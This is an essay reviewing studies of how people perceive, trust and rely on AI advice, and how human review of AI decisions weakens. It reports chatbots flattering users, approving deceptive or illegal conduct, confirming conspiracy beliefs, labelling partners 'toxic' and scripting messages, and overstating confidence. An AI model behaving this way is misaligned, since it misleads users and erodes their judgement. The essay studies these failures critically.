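Labeling a reply as human or AI matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that when researchers prompted the AI to show that it understood a person's emotions, people rated the reply almost the same under either label. When they prompted it to share the person's feelings or express concern, people rated the reply higher if they thought a human had written it. This is probably because readers can tell from the text whether a reply fits their situation, but have to infer from its source whether anyone cares.

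People may react even to the suspicion that AI was involved. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply found it less empathic, though nobody had suggested this to them. Zhao found no statistically significant effect in her smaller sample. If the effect is real, a condolence letter that a friend polished with a chatbot may be better written but less comforting to a reader who suspects the chatbot's help.

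### Dislike of AI or favour towards humans

If people rate advice labeled as AI lower than advice labeled as human, they could be marking AI down or marking humans up. Good experiences with AI might win over people who dislike it, but a better-written AI reply may not change the minds of people who value human effort or attention for its own sake.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how people rate the text without a label. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) included such a baseline in a study of advertising and campaign copy. Humans wrote some of the copy alone, GPT-4 wrote some alone, and one of them finalised the rest after seeing the other's work. Without labels, people preferred the copy that GPT-4 had written or finalised, according to a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023). MIT Sloan reports that knowing the source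 raised people's opinion of copy in which humans were involved but didn't change their opinion of the AI's copy.

This is less clear for personal advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), about 1,050 people rated medical advice that supposedly came from a human, an AI or both together. They rated the "human" advice as more empathic and more reliable than either alternative, by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations, and rated the other two about the same. If people gave credit just for human involvement, adding a human to the AI should have raised the ratings. A clinic that tells patients its doctors work with an AI may therefore get no more trust than one that uses the AI alone, even if the doctors catch many of its errors.

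Lower ratings also don't necessarily mean less influence. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labeling the source as an AI or a human expert made no difference, even though most participants believed the labels. People may treat personal advice differently, but they could well follow a chatbot's advice even if they find it a little cold because it comes from an AI. A label is therefore a doubtful safeguard against bad advice.

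### Choosing whom to ask

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned people the replies they rated. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between human and AI replies. In three of their four experiments, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then took a reply from one of two decks of cards, accurately labelled "human" and "AI". In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI would respond to each, knowing that they would later receive real replies to two of them.

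On average, participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher in all four experiments. On seven-point scales, the AI's replies scored 0.89 points higher in the first experiment and 0.26 points higher in the one with real situations. The gap was smallest, at about 0.2 points, in the experiment where crisis responders and other writers selected for their empathy wrote the human replies. Participants also chose the human most often in that experiment.

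Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox", but the preference for humans is mild. About a quarter of participants in the first and fourth experiments chose the AI most of the time. In the second, people barely differed in how often they chose the human, which suggests that most of them sometimes chose the human and sometimes the AI, perhaps out of curiosity. People also rated only the replies they had asked for. If they chose the AI for situations they thought would suit it, its ratings may be somewhat inflated.

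In these studies, the human adviser was always a stranger, such as a student or another survey participant. Someone who prefers a chatbot's advice to a stranger's might still rather ask her sister.

Some people want a human so much that the reply hardly matters. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, described an experiment in which people could have a chatbot's response at once or wait for a human's. According to Nautilus, 40 per cent were willing to wait up to two years for the human. A reply that arrives after two years is little help with last week's quarrel, and it is easy to say that one would wait. But the Harvard Business School AI Institute adds that some participants chose to wait just so that a human would read about their experience, even if nobody wrote back. No improvement in the AI's wording could give them that. Those who chose the AI mainly wanted a fast answer or were curious.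 (People may also choose an AI because a human would embarrass them.)

### Whether people like advice that harms them

The ratings discussed so far concern how a reply made people feel. People can judge that for themselves, but they are less able to judge whether the advice was good. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulating her may find the answer caring and clear, but it is based only on her side of the story.

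Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a conversation disempowering if it leads a user to believe something false, to make value judgements that aren't really her own, or to act against her values. Transcripts rarely show this directly, so they had a Claude model rate each conversation's potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. (Several of the researchers, including Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.)

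Severe potential was rare. Anthropic puts it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' belief that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages for the user to send word for word. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

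The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This pattern held in every subject area, so it isn't merely a result of people complaining more about faulty code, for example, than about relationship advice.

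Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or carried out actions it had scripted, such as sending a message it had drafted, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

The fall in approval partly reflects how the researchers identified harm, so it does not by itself show that people recognise bad advice once they have tried it. The researchers often identified harmful value judgements and actions by signs of regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message she had sent. People who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The researchers would not count anyone who sent a harmful message and never mentioned it again. They could identify false beliefs without signs of regret, and most of the users who acted on such beliefs went on believing them.

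People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. These data also don't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer.

### Flattery, trust and coming back

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on flattering AI, beginning with a comparison of how 11 AI models and humans responded to people's accounts of their own behaviour. The models approved of the behaviour 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when it involved deception or something illegal. The Decoder describes one case in which somebody asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate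 that the park had no bins.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people and found that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In the 2025 version of the paper, which reported two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI increased how right people thought they were by 25 per cent and reduced their willingness to make amends by 28 per cent. People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

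Some of these participants may have been in the right and had no reason to apologise, but that should have been about equally common among people who talked to a less flattering AI. So the flattered group became surer of themselves because of how the AI responded, not because they had a better case.

This gives a company a commercial reason to keep the flattery, since people return to a product they trust. Nautilus reports that when OpenAI made ChatGPT less "effusively agreeable", users complained that it sounded like a robot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reversed the change. Users may have missed the warmth more than the agreement, and an AI can be friendly while telling someone she is wrong. But a company can't tell from complaints alone which of the two users missed.

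### When users enjoy the fault

User approval helps catch faults that annoy people. If a chatbot books the wrong flight, its user will probably complain. But approval is a weak check on flattery, because flattery makes people more likely to approve.

Suppose 1,000 people describe quarrels in which they were at fault. One version of a chatbot tells them they were at fault, and 600 approve of the answer. Another tells them they were right, and 800 approve. A company that keeps the more popular version will keep the second, which was wrong every time. Surveying 100,000 people would only make the company more confident in the mistake, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that all the ratings share.

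Approval can also influence how companies train their models. Many use a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and rewards the AI for producing them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. They generated up to 32 replies to each and picked the one the preference model scored highest, which didn't substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so this result is mildly reassuring about what such training encourages, but the problem remained. Anthropic says flattery has declined across generations of its models but hasn't disappeared.

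A company could learn more by asking users for a second rating a few weeks later, when they know how a quarrel or job application turned out. It could also measure whether the advice improved their lives. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

A later rating would catch some of the messages that people regret sending, including those from users who never returned to complain. But a user who has wrongly come to believe that her colleagues are spying on her will probably give the conversation another thumbs up if she still believes it a month later. To find that error, somebody has to check what the chatbot told her against evidence from outside the conversation.

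## How well does trust track how good the AI is?

People's trust in an AI only loosely tracks its quality, and they are especially bad at telling which of its answers are wrong. This is hard to study with personal advice, because people may never agree on which advice was right. Researchers can instead use tasks that have right answers, such as exam questions, logic puzzles and spotting fake hotel reviews, to test whether people trust an AI more when it is right.

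### Trusting the system and trusting the answer

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what a system can do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted an automated navigation system. They failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

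A person can be right about how well a system performs on average and still not know when to doubt it. Lee and See therefore add two properties of trust. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between better and worse performance. Specificity is whether she adjusts her trust for a particular function or moment, or has only one level of trust for the whole system.

Suppose a benefits office's AI gets 95 per cent of renewals and 75 per cent of new claims right, and drafts 100 decisions of each kind. A clerk who believes it is right 85 per cent of the time is correct about the average. But if she has time to check only 40 drafts and picks them at random, she will look at about six of the 30 errors. If she knew that the AI made more errors on new claims and picked all 40 drafts from those, she would look at about ten.

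People don't necessarily learn how accurate a system is by using it. In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments, participants thought that the system detecting objects in images was getting worse and that the one classifying texts was getting better, although the accuracy of both stayed the same.

Trust also explains only part of what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-reported trust and how often they followed the AI's advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. People who made more use of the evidence behind the advice tended to trust the AI less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust may lead people to check, but checking may also reveal faults that make them trust the AI less.

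### When people switch and when they hold firm

To find out whether people rely on an AI at the right times, researchers need to know what they would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person decide before and after seeing the AI's advice, as in experiments on the weight of advice. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right, and calculate two shares:

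- *relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer;
- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person holds firm.

Both shares would be 1 for someone who always knew whom to believe. A low first share means underreliance, and a low second share means overreliance.

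Suppose a clerk must approve or refuse each of 100 cases. Her first decision is right in 70 and the AI is right in 80. Both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6. In 24 cases she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 18 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 18/24 = 0.75. In the other 14 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her decision in 7, so her relative self-reliance is 7/14 = 0.50. If she also keeps her decision whenever the AI agrees with it, she gets 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 cases right.

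She would have got 80 cases right by always following the AI, and 94 with perfect reliance. She corrects seven of the AI's errors but rejects its correct advice six times, so she gets one more case right than it does. The table compares her with clerks who face the same 100 cases but trust the AI either more or less than she does.

| Clerk | Switches when the AI is right (of 24) | Holds firm when the AI is wrong (of 14) | Right in the end (of 100) |
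|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 14 | 70 |
| Is wary of it | 12 | 10 | 78 |
| Clerk in the example | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| Always follows it | 24 | 0 | 80 |
| Relies on it perfectly | 24 | 14 | 94 |

If the wary clerk comes to trust the AI completely, her accuracy rises from 78 to 80. Her manager would see an improvement, but the clerk has gone from stopping ten of the AI's errors to stopping none.

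More trust raises accuracy here because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. If a clerk can't tell good advice from bad and follows it in a share *f* of the disagreements, the number she gets right is, on average:

56 + 24*f* + 14(1 − *f*) = 70 + 10*f*

The number of cases she gets right rises with *f*, up to 80 when she follows the AI every time. So a clerk who can't spot the AI's errors does best by giving up her own judgement, and even then she only equals the AI. The clerk in the example followed the AI in 25 of the 38 disagreements. Someone who followed it equally often but at random would have got about 77 cases right, so her ability to tell good advice from bad helped her get about four more right.

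Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a similar result for people who see the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, as most reviewers do. People who can't distinguish right from wrong recommendations will on average do no better than the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues also show why accuracy is a poor measure of whether a change to a system has helped its users. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time, users who follow half of its recommendations at random get 50 per cent of decisions right. One change to the system might lead them to follow only 30 per cent of the recommendations, all of them correct, while another might lead them to follow 90 per cent, including all the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 60 per cent in both cases, although they catch all of the AI's errors after the first change and none after the second.

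As an AI improves, a reviewer can correctly override fewer of its decisions. If it gets 97 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, at most three overrides can be correct. A clerk who overrides seven of the 100 will reverse at least four correct decisions and fix at most three wrong ones, so there would have been fewer errors without her review. But some errors matter more than others. Her review may still have been worthwhile if she wrongly delayed four small payments but prevented one family from losing its home.

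Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. By that standard, the clerk who gets 81 right relies on the AI appropriately, even though she let through half of the errors she knew enough to stop. They note that one could also judge appropriateness ethically, since people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty of oversight. A reviewer's employer should probably care more about the share of those errors the reviewer stops (0.50 for the clerk) than about the total number of correct answers.

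In the example, the two shares also leave out the 62 of 100 cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and Schemmer and colleagues both say that nobody can infer reliance from such cases. In six of these, the person and the AI are both wrong, and the AI's agreement may make the error harder to notice. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people at work often make no independent decision before they see an AI's output, and that asking for one in an experiment may make people cling to it.

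### What makes an answer look right

Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question has to judge an AI's reply by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Each read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice, from high school to professional exam level, or short trivia.

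The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Users don't normally see these figures. In UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls the two problems they found a calibration gap ("a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know") and a discrimination gap. These correspond roughly to Lee and See's calibration and resolution.

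Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen correct answer is rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would achieve this half the time. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated the correct answer higher about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, and the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it.

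In the multiple-choice experiments, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right, and participants may have expected the accuracy they were used to on easier questions. But this can't explain why participants were poor at telling good answers from bad, since a mixture of easy and hard questions should make that easier.

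A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were most confident in answers that began with "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons. Yet people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after the long versions (54 per cent) than after the shortest (57 per cent).

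So people do respond sensibly to expressions of doubt, and wording that matched the models' internal confidence narrowed both gaps. But a model can express too much confidence, and a reader who takes that confidence at face value will trust it too much. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes Carnegie Mellon University research in which four language models, like the human participants, tended to overestimate how well they would do at trivia questions or at predicting American football games.

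Better confidence judgements don't always lead to better decisions either. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose an answer themselves, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Their accuracy didn't improve when the wording matched the model's confidence, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which answer is better. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and an expert given the same warning might be able to find a better answer.

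### Explanations that increase agreement

Developers often add explanations hoping people will notice bad reasoning, but explanations can also make advice more persuasive. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

Schemmer and colleagues used their two shares to separate these effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. For half the participants, coloured highlights marked the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. The AI was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time, so participants would see plenty of bad advice.

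People who had been wrong switched to correct advice 29.6 per cent of the time without highlighting and 38.9 per cent with it. People who had been right held firm against wrong advice 71.9 per cent of the time without highlighting and 69.5 per cent with it, which was not a significant difference. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often. That may be too generous, because the estimates are imprecise enough that highlighting could have reduced how often people held firm against wrong advice by as much as ten percentage points.

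Average trust in the AI was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. A company that only surveyed users' trust would have concluded that the explanations made no difference, even though people acted on the advice differently.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a newer experiment with explanations in ordinary language. The explanations increased appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, again not a significant difference. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, with no sign that the effect depended on whether the AI was right. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people got better at telling correct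 advice from incorrect. The result fits the example of the clerk who follows the AI more often and gets more cases right without getting better at finding its errors.

### When people adopt a wrong answer

People can use a chatbot before they have formed any view of their own. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step of a problem and keeps control of the rest.

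They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a laboratory. About a third had no AI, and the rest could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short justification.

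Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People without AI got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0 per cent right when the AI's answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how often the AI misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answers anyway. Shaw and Nave didn't collect people's answers before they saw the AI's, so we can't calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two shares from this experiment. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm, but it includes puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people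 did consult it.

Access to the AI also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 among those without AI. Within the AI group, confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. This is a problem for oversight because a person who feels more confident after consulting an AI has less reason to check the answer.

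In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants without the time limit who consulted the AI followed 80.3 per cent of its correct answers and 74.6 per cent of its wrong ones. Under time pressure, the figures were 67.4 and 72.3 per cent. The apparent reversal isn't statistically reliable, but neither group distinguished well between correct and wrong answers. People without the time limit who used the AI at least twice got 80.0 per cent of puzzles right when it was set to answer correctly and 20.4 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly.

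In a third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so not knowing about the AI's mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on an intelligence test were less likely to. But Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. They suggest that people who are generally trusting may be better at adjusting their trust to a system's performance. Participants in the 1993 study were monitoring a machine for failures, whereas Shaw and Nave's were looking for help with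 a puzzle, so trust may have different effects in the two roles. It would be risky to select reviewers for their distrust of AI based on the puzzle results alone.

People ignored most of the correct advice about the hotel reviews but accepted most of the wrong advice about the puzzles, probably in large part because the procedures differed. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants the AI's advice after they had committed to an answer, whether or not they wanted it. Shaw and Nave let participants ask a fluent chatbot before they had thought about the puzzle, and participants presumably asked when they were stuck. Many people now use AI this way. Both experiments used crowd workers or volunteers with little at stake, so professional reviewers may behave differently.

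### Are people and AI better together?

If people could tell when an AI was wrong, a person working with an AI should usually do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling more than 300 effect sizes from over 100 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The effect was *g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. (Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size, and here a negative value means that the combination did worse.)

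This is a demanding comparison. The wary clerk gets 78 cases right with the AI and would get 70 alone, but she would count as a loss here because the AI alone gets 80. So AI may still help the people who use it, but the result is evidence against the belief that adding a person to an AI will generally make decisions more accurate.

The average also combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can recognise bad suggestions, whereas people who are worse than the AI often reject good ones. If so, human review is least likely to improve accuracy where the AI is strongest, which is also where an organisation has most reason to use it.

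The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled all predate the current models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) continues their work with a self-updating meta-analysis, in which AI agents find new studies, screen them and extract the results with minimal human involvement. Its estimate for the same comparison is *g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18.

The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the combinations haven't clearly become worse, but newer studies haven't reversed the result. If AI has overtaken people on more of the tasks researchers study, we would expect larger losses based on the 2024 split. The average of −0.35 fits that explanation but can't confirm it, because the mix of tasks and participants may also have changed.

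Neither meta-analysis measures whether a reviewer prevents disasters. Most accuracy scores give trivial and ruinous errors the same weight, so a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops the ruinous ones. To find out whether she does, an organisation would have to record how serious each of the AI's errors is and whether she catches it.

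## How does growing trust weaken the person who checks?

Trust in an AI can weaken human checking even when the trust is justified. A reviewer who correctly believes that an AI rarely makes mistakes has less reason to look for them, and if she stops looking, every remaining mistake gets through. Even if she keeps looking, she may miss more of them because they are rare, because the AI's answer has influenced her own, or because she is out of practice. The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven, and in several experiments professionals trusted the AI too little.

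### When checking stops being worth it

A simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, explains how a better AI can fail to make anyone safer. Suppose it costs $2 of a clerk's time to check one of the AI's decisions. A check catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through costs $500. If a share *p* of the AI's decisions are wrong, the average saving from one check is:

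*p* × 0.8 × $500 = $400*p*

This exceeds the $2 cost only if *p* is above 0.5 per cent.

A clerk checks an AI's decisions on claims when it gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Out of 10,000 decisions, 200 are wrong, and she catches 160 and misses 40. Then a new version arrives that gets only 0.4 per cent wrong, and she stops checking. It makes 40 errors in 10,000 decisions, and all of them get through. The AI now makes one-fifth as many errors, but just as many claimants receive a wrong decision.

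The table adds two clerks who are mistaken about how good the AI is.

| True error rate | Rate the clerk believes | Does she check? | Errors that get through (of 10,000 cases) | Cost of checks and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Yes | 40 | $40,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | No | 40 | $20,000 |
| 2% | 0.4% | No | 200 | $100,000 |
| 0.4% | 2% | Yes | 8 | $24,000 |

If $500 covers the full harm of an error, the clerk is right to stop checking when the error rate is 0.4 per cent. Continuing to check would cost $20,000 and prevent 32 errors worth $16,000. The office has taken the whole benefit of the better AI as saved time, which may disappoint anyone who expected fewer errors.

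Small improvements in the AI can even let more errors through. When its error rate is just above 0.5 per cent, about 50 decisions are wrong and the clerk catches all but 10. If the rate falls just below 0.5 per cent, she stops checking and all 50 get through. The rate would have to fall to 0.1 per cent before claimants were as safe without her checks as they had been with them.

The clerk who believes the AI's error rate is 0.4 per cent when it is 2 per cent will struggle to notice her mistake, because once she stops checking, she no longer sees the AI's errors. If an update makes the AI worse, or it makes more errors on a new kind of claim, her opinion of it may not change.

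She would also be wrong to rely on the average error rate if she can tell risky claims from safe ones. Suppose 30 of the 40 errors fall among 1,000 complicated claims. Checking only those claims costs $2,000 and prevents 24 errors that would have cost $12,000, even though the AI's overall error rate is too low for checking every claim to save money.

So far the clerk has weighed each error as if she would lose the whole $500 herself. In a benefits office the claimant usually bears the loss, and the clerk may risk only an awkward conversation with her manager. If an error costs her the equivalent of $50, checking is worthwhile for her only when more than 5 per cent of decisions are wrong. If she knows the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, she would therefore approve everything without checking, and 200 errors would get through. Her choice is rational given her own risk, but it harms claimants,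 and teaching her more about the AI's accuracy wouldn't help because she already knows the error rate.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell’Acqua, builds a similar model for recruiters. An AI estimates how likely a candidate is to be good, and the recruiter can either follow it or make the effort to find out for certain. Suppose she finds the effort worthwhile only when the risk of a wrong decision is above 10 per cent. If the AI gives a candidate an 80 per cent chance of being good, she investigates. If it gives 95 per cent, she hires without investigating and is wrong one time in 20.

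A more accurate AI makes more of these confident predictions, so the recruiter investigates less. She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she investigates everybody, or with a perfect AI, because it never misleads her. She makes mistakes only when the AI is somewhere in between, so her accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a recruiter who makes the effort is never wrong. Dell'Acqua expects the same tension if effort only improves her accuracy.

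To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform. Each decided which of 44 candidates to interview for a job that required mathematics. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's real score. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right 75 per cent, 85 per cent or practically all of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each one.

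The table gives the results for the other 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application | How often recruiters followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 | – |
| 75% | 75% | 30 | 53% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the better one, but recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI at all. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the weaker AI increased people's effort than that the better AI reduced it. The extra time also fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the task to about 8 in the second. Recruiters with the weaker AI did not open significantly more sections of each application, so they may have spent some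 of the extra time puzzling over the recommendation.

The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point between the two groups could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the finding on time. He also points out that, besides the different percentages, one AI was described as having performed "very well" and the other "well", which may have influenced the recruiters.

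In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, although that difference was not significant either. A popular book by Ethan Mollick, quoted by Collins, exaggerates the finding by saying that they made worse decisions.

A survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, fits the idea that trust reduces effort. They asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of using generative AI in their jobs and collected 936. People who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more. These are people's own accounts of their thinking, and the cause is uncertain. Someone who asks an AI to reformat a list may both trust it and think little because the task is easy.

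### Watching for rare errors

In the model, a clerk who checks always catches 80 per cent of errors. That is probably optimistic when errors are rare, because people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Drawing on studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

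Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated a related effect in 2005 by asking volunteers to find a tool among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up the search sooner, and this happened even though the tools were no harder to see.

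This mechanism doesn't require trust. If the AI makes very few errors, even a clerk who dislikes it and means to catch it out will go days without finding one. Trust may add to the problem if a clerk also waits for the AI to show her where to look. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) describes work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people with none. Those with the aid missed some events because it had not flagged them.

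Wolfe's volunteers searched artificial images, and Skitka's research long predates today's AI. A clerk checking a well-written draft decision has a different task, because an error may be a missing fact rather than an object on a screen. I still expect her to miss more errors when they are rare, since she has even less idea than the volunteers did of what an error will look like.

### Starting from the AI's answer

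Even a reviewer who examines every case may not judge each one independently, because she has usually seen the AI's answer first. Psychologists call it *anchoring* when people give too much weight to the first information they receive.

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82 and 45 per cent. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped, so the gaps overstate the harm from wrong ones. But wrong suggestions clearly misled even very experienced radiologists.

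In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathologists, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

Without time pressure, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29 readings, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side, also matching the AI.

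By this measure the AI corrected fewer judgements than it spoiled, even though it brought estimates closer to the truth overall. A laboratory that tracked only the average error would have missed this. The 7 per cent figure is a share of all readings, including the many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The share of correct judgements that people abandoned when the AI contradicted them must therefore be higher.

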